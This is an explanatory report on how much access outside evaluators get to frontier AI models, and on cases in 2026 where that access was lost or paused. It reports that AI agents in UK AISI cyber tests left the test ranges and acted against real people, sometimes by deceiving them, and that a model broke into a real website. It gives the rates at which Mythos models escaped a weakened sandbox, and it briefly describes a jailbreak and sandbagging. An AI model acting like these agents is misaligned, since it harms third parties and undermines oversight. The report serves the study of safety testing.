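# Loss of evaluator access to AI systems and its effect on safety assurance

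## Who tests AI systems from outside, and what access they need

Independent evaluators are people and organisations outside an AI company that test its systems. They look for dangerous capabilities (such as helping with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks), safeguards that a determined user can get around, and unsafe behaviour by the system itself. AI companies cite this work when they make a safety claim, a statement that a named system is acceptably safe under stated conditions. Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that give others good reason to believe such a claim. Outside testing supplies a part of this assurance that the company cannot supply alone, but most such testing depends on access that the company grants voluntarily and that can end.

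Loss of access mainly affects closed frontier models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a model is closed if its developer keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, on its own servers. Open-weight models are less affected because anyone can download one and keep testing it for years.

### The evaluators

The UK and US governments each have a body that tests AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 and now part of the Cabinet Office, tests systems before and after launch and reports annual funding of £66 million. The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some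 of them on unreleased models. CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

The field outside government is small and specialised. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit, measures how well models can carry out substantial tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues unintended aims. The company Irregular tests models' hacking ability, often as a contractor to the developers. Academics mostly work with the access any customer can buy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the dedicated workforce, including government institutes, is probably a few hundred full-time people.

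A company's own testers know how their colleagues built the system, and they have more computing power and better tools than any outsider. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for also wanting outside testers. Teams that work closely together come to share assumptions and leave doubts unspoken. And the company that must judge whether a model is too risky to release is also racing to release it, so its safety staff can be pressured to narrow their tests or sign off early.

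Outside evaluators have incentives that can affect their findings. They need good relations with a developer to see its next model, which, as Brundage and colleagues point out, is a reason to soften a harsh finding. Payment can also influence them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. A government institute with its own budget is more independent of the developer than a paid contractor is, but both need the developer to give them access.

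Some outside evaluators run their own tests, and some experts try a model on problems from their own field and report how useful it was. Others only review the company's methods. OpenAI chose this kind of review for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, because the experiments needed infrastructure that few outsiders have. Reviewers can catch a bad experimental design this way, but they can't tell whether someone else running the experiment would get the same result.

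### What an outsider can test during a model's life

During training, a developer saves successive copies of the model, called checkpoints. An outsider with several checkpoints can see when a capability appears. The developer's staff may then use the finished or unfinished model inside the company before any customer sees it, and some models may never go on sale. Outsiders usually cannot observe this internal use, although a few embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside a developer with access like an employee's, have begun to cover it.

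Testing just before release is the best-known stage, and the one where a bad finding can still stop or delay a launch. However, the developer has not yet finished the model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can change considerably during an evaluation of 20 business days, so that the evaluator's version differs from the one customers get. To rule this out, someone has to identify the exact snapshot, or fixed version of the model, that was tested and show that the company serves only that snapshot. This checkable link is called a chain of custody.

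After release, anyone with an account can run tests. But the safeguards are now in place, so a refusal may hide information the model could provide, and query limits can prevent an evaluator from running enough trials. Some questions do belong to this stage, such as whether a company notices a customer who splits a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts. An evaluator can only test that fairly as an ordinary customer, because special treatment would distort the result.

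A developer can retrain the model behind a product, rewrite its standing instructions or change which model answers which request, all without changing the product's name. Such a change is a silent update if it materially affects behaviour and the company does not publicly disclose it. Brundage and colleagues describe updates that arrived in the middle of an evaluation and invalidated the earlier results. They also describe providers that switched to weaker or compressed models under heavy load without telling anyone.

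Once the developer retires a model, nobody outside can repeat an old test on it or check whether its successor is safer. Charnock and colleagues argue for "stable access", meaning continued access to a model after newer versions have replaced it, because independent replication depends on such access.

### Kinds of access

The simplest kind of access is the public API (application programming interface), through which a program sends prompts to a model and receives its answers. A researcher might send a thousand chemistry questions from a paid account and count the correct replies. When the model refuses a question, she learns that the safeguard held against that wording, but not whether the model could have answered correctly.

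Testing a version with reduced safeguards avoids this problem. OpenAI gave biology experts a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful, and asked them to try scenarios they devised themselves. The experts then scored how much the model would help a novice. According to NIST, developers frequently provide such models to CAISI.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An evaluator who can read all of it may catch a model sandbagging (failing a test on purpose) when the wrong answer alone would look like ignorance. OpenAI let several organisations read GPT-5's full chain of thought.

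An evaluator with access to the model's weights can also train it a little further on dangerous material to see whether an ability emerges that no prompt brought out, or examine its activations, the internal signals it produces as it works, for signs of sandbagging. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while the evaluator works on site or through a special interface.

Evaluators need internal records and access to staff to check claims that they can't test by prompting a model. For example, if a company claims to monitor everything its AI agents do on its own network, evaluators can verify this only by examining the logs and perhaps interviewing the engineer who runs the monitor. Brundage and colleagues also list incident reports, records of computing use and board minutes among the things an auditor might need.

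Charnock and colleagues classify evaluators' access along three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time. Information covers the training data, the set-up in which the model runs, and the company's own test results and safety measures. They use these dimensions to define three Access Levels, each including everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
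|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts and answers, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, safety filters on or off | Sensitive topics in the training data, standing instructions, brief statements about internal tests, design and performance of the filters | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, models posing low systemic risk |
| AL2, grey-box | Further training on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks its words, word probabilities, filter responses | Tool and run-time settings, detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
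| AL3, white-box | Full view of internal signals, training towards objectives the evaluator sets, direct access to the filters | Detailed breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, staff access rules | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in capability, release decisions that depend on the result |

The paper calls AL1 "minimal", but it requires much more access than a customer gets with a public account. The paper considers AL2 feasible for frontier companies today and treats AL3 as experimental. The levels are meant to match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though the paper acknowledges that others may read the code differently.

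More of one kind of access only partly makes up for less of another. Access to a model's word probabilities lets an evaluator estimate its performance from fewer trials, which helps when time is short. Extensive documentation does not help an evaluator who has no time to read it. A backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger, is very hard to find from outside even with the complete training data.

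Researchers also define the types of access differently. Charnock and colleagues count chain of thought as black-box access. Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box, and put helpful-only models in a separate "outside-the-box" category. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, adopts the three Access Levels but moves raw chain of thought up to AL2. Readers therefore cannot tell from the term "black-box access" in an evaluation report whether the evaluator saw the model's reasoning, so an itemised list of what the evaluator could access is more useful than the label.

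Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Word probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, and an evaluator's notes on how to defeat a filter would be useful to an attacker. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, audit trails and temporary accounts that expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues name "access persistence" as a security risk in its own right and recommend time limits. Good security practice therefore already includes ending an evaluator's access on a set date, even if the model is still in use.

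### Access gaps and their causes

An access gap is a period in which a company is developing, using or selling a system and no independent evaluator can test the version in use. If one institute loses access while another keeps testing, the loss affects the institute and everyone who relied on it, but it does not create an access gap. Public release closes the gap in the narrowest sense, because anyone can then send prompts. But an evaluator who has only the public product still cannot measure what the system could do if it did not refuse requests. It is therefore more useful to ask whether any independent evaluator has the depth of access that a particular safety claim requires.

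Gaps in access can easily arise because developers are rarely obliged to provide it. UK AISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes. All five major US developers have similar arrangements with CAISI, which lacks permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House framework for testing frontier models is also voluntary and was still unpublished in September 2026. The EU's code comes closer to an obligation for the companies that sign it.

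The simplest cause of a gap in access is that the developer withholds the model. It may fear leaks, have a launch date to meet, or lack the staff to supervise visitors, and it need not give a reason. Anthropic's decision not to submit one model to UK AISI in September 2026, described in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, was an example, according to public accounts. The same article covers reports of a White House request later that month that two companies withhold models from the institute. Governments can also block access through general laws. Brundage and colleagues observe that Chinese rules on moving data abroad and American export controls may each keep foreign evaluators out. An evaluator may be unable to tell whether a company or a government blocked access, since in both cases it does not receive the model. The difference matters because a developer willing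 to give access cannot lift a government's ban.

Sometimes an evaluator stops testing a model because funding runs out, or because its small staff decides that they should study another model that poses more risk or would teach them more. Another evaluator can take over if one with the right skills is free, but so few people work in the field that there may not be one.

An evaluator can also lose access to a model without anyone deciding to remove it. When the developer updates or retires the model, the evaluator's login can keep working while the answers come from a different system. This kind of gap is the hardest to notice. The evaluator then needs either continued access to the old snapshot or a fresh test of the new one, because new permission does not fix the problem.

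Lastly, a product's terms of use can forbid the attempts at misuse that a security researcher wants to make. An honest researcher then cannot run these tests, even though the product is on open sale. Brundage and colleagues favour safe harbours, which are legal protections for people who do such research in good faith.

An evaluator can have access to a model without having the right to publish what it finds. In contract excerpts that OpenAI has made public, an outside evaluator may publish research only after the company has reviewed and approved it in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model or snapshot still unreleased on the planned publication date, and whatever the evaluator discovered by using it. OpenAI describes the review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after it.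 Under such terms, an evaluator can have excellent access to a model that is never released and be unable to tell the public anything about it. Conversely, an evaluator whose access has ended may still be free to discuss what it found in the older version. Losing access stops an evaluator from gathering new evidence, whereas a bar on publishing restricts the evidence to the parties to the agreement, so nobody else can tell whether the lack of a report means the results were good or bad.

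## Cases of lost or interrupted access in 2026

Several times between June and October 2026, outside evaluators lost access to a leading model, permission to publish their findings, or the ability to run their riskiest tests safely. Government officials caused some of these interruptions, and others followed accidents in the evaluators' own test environments.

### The export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

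In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offered the same underlying model as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was on general sale with safeguards. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was available to a limited group of organisations, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains.

On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter that placed both models under export controls, the rules that limit what American firms may pass to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, in or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported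 that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers call the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for all users because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Willison (2026) reported that his script, which sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, stopped getting replies at 9:59 pm, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. An evaluator using an ordinary account would have had no more notice than Willison did.

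Officials gave no details of their concern in the letter. In the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic understood that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and replied that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

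The safety claim in open dispute was that the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards was narrow and gave an attacker little that commercially available models did not. An independent evaluator could have tested this by trying the same request on other codebases and comparing the results with those of rival models. With Fable 5 switched off, evaluators could test only the rival models. The government had shown Anthropic no written evidence, and Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in its own interpretation, so outsiders had little basis for choosing between the two accounts.

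It is unclear whether any independent evaluator kept access. Anthropic wrote of disabling the models for "all our customers" and later for "all users", but an evaluator with a special arrangement might be neither. Greenberg Traurig and the press discuss customers, employees and federal agencies, but do not mention evaluators. The order's wording would have covered most of the likely staff of a British institute. An American evaluator with only American staff could have continued lawfully if Anthropic had maintained separate access for it. UK AISI's *Incident Report* shows that the institute was running Mythos 5 by 25 July, when its tests of the model began to go wrong. If the institute lost access in June, it regained it within about six weeks.

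The shutdown limited the harm that an unchecked model could do, since customers lost access at the same time as the testers. But in the last week of June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The version with fewer safeguards was therefore back in use while foreign nationals, including evaluators, were still shut out. Bove does not name the agencies, so it is unclear whether CAISI was one of them.

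The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that only selected US organisations had access to Mythos 5 at first, while Anthropic negotiated with the government over its other American and foreign partners. In return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release. Anthropic's commitments concern future conduct, and neither Bove nor Sobhan reports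 an independent test of the jailbreak that started the dispute.

OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. A restricted launch like this also keeps the model from academics who test with ordinary paid accounts, even though they haven't lost any access they already had.

### The halt to CAISI's public assessments

In the same month, the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models, although CAISI continued testing. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, gave the instruction, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. The ban was to last while the government implemented an executive order that President Trump had signed the week before. Under that order, as Sobhan describes it, developers may voluntarily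 offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them.

The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and a White House spokeswoman responded with a general statement about agencies working together. Its sources give two compatible explanations. One is national security, since models that can carry out cyberattacks had alarmed the administration. The other is a contest over who should control testing. Some officials believed that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say, and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memo from the same week left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. In April, White House officials had asked CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of starting. While the order was being completed, they also made CAISI take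 down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

In this case, customers, foreign governments and researchers lost access to CAISI's test results, some of which they had previously been able to read. Nobody lost access to a model, so CAISI could still run tests, and other agencies could still act on its findings. But if a developer said that CAISI had tested its new model, outside readers now had only the developer's account of the test. OpenAI supported CAISI, pressing officials to preserve its powers and publicly calling for it to receive more resources.

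CAISI's name soon appeared on public work again. Around 23 July, AISI posted a joint British and American assessment, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI had developed with the centre. Scale itself ran about 30 models on them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reported that on 16 October the centre and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. None of this was a CAISI assessment of a new model from an American developer, which would bear on the safety claims of the companies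 CAISI mostly works with. It is unclear whether the June instruction still applied in October.

### Pauses after accidents in testing

An evaluator that has a model and permission to test it may also decide to stop, as UK AISI did on 28 July. It had been measuring how well AI agents could break into simulated networks called cyber ranges. To find the most the models could do, it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking requests) and left the agents connected to the open internet, as a real attacker would be.

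The institute ran seven models 122 times in all. In 10 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations, in some cases by deceiving them. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious attempts failed, and the institute found no resulting harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only an alert human had prevented harm. General security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models.

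The institute includes its own failings among the causes. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Nobody was watching the runs live, and the agents had no instructions about what they could do on the internet. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions, so faulty prompts are only part of the explanation.

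UK AISI then set three conditions for resuming its highest-risk cyber tests. First, staff would have to justify internet access each time, with fine-grained controls on where traffic could go; they had previously granted access by default on the cyber ranges. Second, monitors would have to follow each test as it ran and be able to block out-of-bounds actions. Third, the institute would redesign the tests so that containment did not depend on the model staying within bounds, and check that agents could solve each task by the intended route. It also planned an outside review of the incident by METR.

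On 1 October, about nine weeks after the halt, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume "most evaluation activity". The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, helped with the changes.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the testing took place in the week before Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 episode became public at the start of September. This was in the middle of the pause, when the institute had suspended its highest-risk cyber tests. The institute has not published a list of the tests it ran on GPT-6 Astra, but they probably did not include the suspended ones. Anyone who learned in September that UK AISI had tested the model would have had to compare that news with the August incident report to suspect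 that some tests were missing.

Results published on 1 December suggest how much such tests can matter. UK AISI had built a hardened range called Zero Energy. With safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra took control of its target in every completed run, as did the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The range had no human defenders, and a routing error gave the models an easier start than the designers intended, so the result does not carry over directly to a well-run company network. It still shows a large jump in ability between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The public learned of the jump from this test, some three months after GPT-6 Astra's pre-release examination. It is not known whether an earlier range would have revealed it in August.

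On 28 September, before announcing any end to the pause, UK AISI published a finding that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had measured this in simulations, so evaluators can evidently study some of the same dangerous behaviour without internet access. However, the conditions that led to the July incident also made the test realistic, and an evaluator that restricts internet access may understate what an attacker with a normal connection could achieve. UK AISI says its new controls are intended to preserve that realism.

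In the same week, on 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about a failure in its capture-the-flag tests, in which a model hunts for hidden information inside a simulated system. According to OpenAI (2026), the models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. The invented name of one target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular paused the evaluations and began repairs. By 4 August it had added safeguards and told OpenAI that the faults were no longer active, although its audit was continuing. OpenAI gave no date for the tests to restart.

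The same test environment had also served other AI companies, and Irregular reported related incidents to them. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one underlying fault in one test scenario. It is reassuring that there was only one fault, but several developers relied on the same scenario. Because the field is so small, a pause at a single contractor can delay outside tests for competing companies at once. The SC Media commentary also raises the possibility that an evaluator who discovers a faulty set-up months later may be unable to tell customers which runs used it, which would cast doubt on results that may have been sound. Anthropic had to review more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs to find three cases in which its models had reached real systems from third-party test environments.

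On 4 August OpenAI announced a review of how it handles outside testing. The review was to cover how the company identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolating tests, handling credentials, monitoring, deciding when to stop and reporting incidents. OpenAI stated that it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation. Settling these matters in advance is sensible, but a stricter process for granting lowered safeguards could also leave evaluators with less of the access they most need, which they would discover only when a request was refused or delayed. The American guidance of 16 October recommends similar precautions. According to The Vanguard USA, it says operators should restart agents only after checking that their monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms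 work, and should bring in independent evaluators to assess them.

### Mythos 5.1 and the request that American testers go first

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only and did not submit it to UK AISI, although it gave access to similar American organisations. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The article says the institute received access to Mythos 5 in April, but the model it received then was the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive that model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

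Anthropic did not explain the decision to the press. Its launch announcement described the model as available only to a set of US organisations and added that the company was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, also told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. So the company was probably excluding all foreign organisations rather than singling out the institute. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

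On 24 September, two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, who had earlier told CAISI to stop publishing. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

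A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models and make sure that US systems were secure before partners received them, according to Mint. The press accounts do not describe the steps involved, but American agencies would presumably look for weaknesses in their own networks that the new model could exploit, and repair them before anyone else received it. The concern had some basis, as CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* noted that Australian officials had disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. UK AISI's own July incident might also have made American officials cautious, though none of the reports gives it as a reason.

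The official added that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's test of GPT-6 Astra before release, unless US authorities had finished with that model first. The British government replied that the risks do not stop at national borders and that no country can tackle them alone, while its officials played down the practical effect. Britain could make a stronger argument about publication. UK AISI publishes much of its work, whereas Cairncross had told CAISI not to publish its assessments. If that June instruction was still in force, a rule that put American testers ahead of British ones would give the earliest access to people who could not share their findings with the public.

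The request formally concerned only the order of testing, but that order can determine whether outside testing happens before a launch, because developers set launch dates without waiting for every evaluator. Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were already out when the story was published. An evaluator that had to wait for an American review would have had access only to the released versions, with their safeguards on, unless the developer also supplied a version with reduced safeguards.

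On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. News outlets disagree about how much this settled. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, presents it as a reversal of the American move, and Narayan had reportedly lobbied for that reversal. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes testing as having resumed after the Trump administration blocked every testing body outside the United States. That goes further than the September reports, which described a request to two companies about one institute. The Indian Express is more careful, noting that the government did not list all the models and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The only model Narayan named came from Google,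 which the reported request did not cover, so his announcement did not establish that UK AISI had received Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol. He also avoided promising that the arrangement would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Better evidence from November and early December shows that UK AISI had early access to models from both of the companies that the White House had approached. UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. OpenAI confirmed that the institute had also had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. AISI's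 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, also drew on the institute's pre-deployment testing.

No account of this recovery mentions a later UK AISI test of Mythos 5.1, and the test of its successor, Mythos 5.2, is a poor substitute. Anthropic ran its recent models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running an AI agent, and counted how often each one used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. By this measure, the version that UK AISI missed was almost seven times as likely to go outside the sandbox as the version it later received. UK AISI had no chance to check Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.1 before customers began to use the model. The American organisations that had early access may have checked it, in which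 case the episode was not an access gap.

### The cases compared

| Case | Dates in 2026 | Who lost what | Stated reason | What went unchecked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June to 1 July | All users lost both models; the position of evaluators is unclear | National security; a suspected jailbreak | Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers little | Controls lifted on conditions; Mythos 5 returned to selected US organisations first |
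| CAISI publication halt | From June | The public lost CAISI's model assessments; testing continued | Putting an executive order into effect | For outside readers, claims about any model that CAISI had tested privately | Joint work and guidance appeared later; unclear whether the halt ended |
| UK AISI pause | 28 July to about 1 October | The institute stopped its highest-risk cyber tests | Agents acted against real people and organisations | The upper limit of new models' hacking ability, probably including GPT-6 Astra's | Most testing could resume after three security changes |
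| Irregular pause | From late July | Developers lost some contracted cyber tests | A configuration error exposed the tests to the internet | Results of the paused evaluations | Fault repaired; no public restart date |
| Mythos 5.1 | From 1 September | UK AISI, like all organisations outside the US, had no access at launch | None given to the press; Anthropic described the release as limited to US organisations | Anthropic's figures on the model's behaviour, as far as UK testers were concerned | UK AISI tested the successor, Mythos 5.2, before its November release |
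| US-first request | Reported 24 September | UK AISI was to wait for new OpenAI and Anthropic models | Securing US systems before sharing with partners | Claims about new models during the wait | UK announced access on 12 October; early access to both companies' models evident by November |

These cases cannot be used to estimate how common such interruptions are, because each became public for reasons that had little to do with its seriousness. Customers noticed the export directive because a product became unavailable overnight, and unnamed officials told reporters about the CAISI instruction and the US-first request. UK AISI and Irregular had to notify the people their tests had affected. When a developer never answers a small nonprofit's request for a helpful-only model, it doesn't make the news. There is also no public register of access agreements from which to calculate a failure rate.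 Nearly all the evidence concerns two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and the American and British governments, so it is of little use for judging how evaluators fare elsewhere, such as with Chinese companies.

Case reports also cannot show what a missing test would have found. By May 2026, UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to The Indian Express, so a full examination of Mythos 5.1 would probably have found something wrong with its safeguards too. The institute's record offers little help in judging whether that flaw would have been quick for Anthropic to fix or serious enough to stop the release. Tests can also uncover problems they were not designed to find. In July, the institute set out to compare two cyber ranges and found that Mythos 5 would deceive strangers on the internet to finish a task.

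## How much access evaluators get before release

In most documented cases, outside evaluators had between three working days and three weeks with a new model before its launch, and they often tested an early version. Developers have become more willing to remove safeguards and show evaluators a model's reasoning, but they have been less willing to give evaluators time.

### From informal pilots to regular testing

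Before launching GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave several early versions to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The testers could not train the model further, and they never had the version that OpenAI launched, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require tests of the final version. METR later asked people not to call this work an audit, since it was an informal pilot under a non-disclosure agreement, with no formal expectation that it would influence the launch.

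In 2024 critics complained that the leading companies hardly used outside evaluators before release. METR's record supports this criticism. It reported on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 and did not publish its next report, on GPT-4o, until August 2024.

That criticism is now out of date. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports up to September 2026, 12 of them produced in partnership with a developer. Partnership does not always mean testing before launch, since the GPT-4o report appeared almost three months after the model did. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, names nine outside groups that tested GPT-5 for dangers such as help with biological weapons, hacking and deception. Not all nine were independent, since one was Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

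### How many days

Published access durations appear in various evaluators' reports and system cards, the safety reports that developers issue with new models. The Substack writer miclchen collected them up to April 2026 in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model to help and then spot-checking and correcting the result. The entries for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agree with the Future of Life Institute's record. However, miclchen credits "Stein et al." with a remark about Sonnet 4.5 that appears in the paper by Charnock and colleagues. The quotation is accurate and the mistake is small, but entries not confirmed elsewhere should be treated as provisional.

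| Model | Evaluator | Disclosed time before launch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | miclchen |
| OpenAI GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks; longest continuous access for any evaluator was over two and up to three weeks | miclchen; Future of Life Institute |
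| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days, two pre-release checkpoints | miclchen |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of the work done in one week | miclchen |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week | miclchen |
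| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week | miclchen |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Not named | Longest was over three and up to five weeks | Future of Life Institute |
| xAI Grok 4 (2025) | Not named | Longest was over five weeks | Future of Life Institute |

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days (four working weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations. In the table, only xAI's figure definitely meets that minimum, though Google's might.

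According to the compilation, GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented access window among recent models, but the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 are longer. xAI gave its figure in response to the Future of Life Institute's survey, which Google also answered. Neither company named its evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them to confirm how long they had.

The number of days between access and launch can overstate the time available for testing. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before release, but gave OpenAI its preliminary results on 1 August. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, for a model that launched on 5 February. Apollo decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop and gave no formal assessment.

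Evaluators given the same number of days may also be able to run very different numbers of tests. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), researchers said they shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage cap. Google gave its evaluators higher limits than paying customers, while the Chinese developer Z.ai reported no limits.

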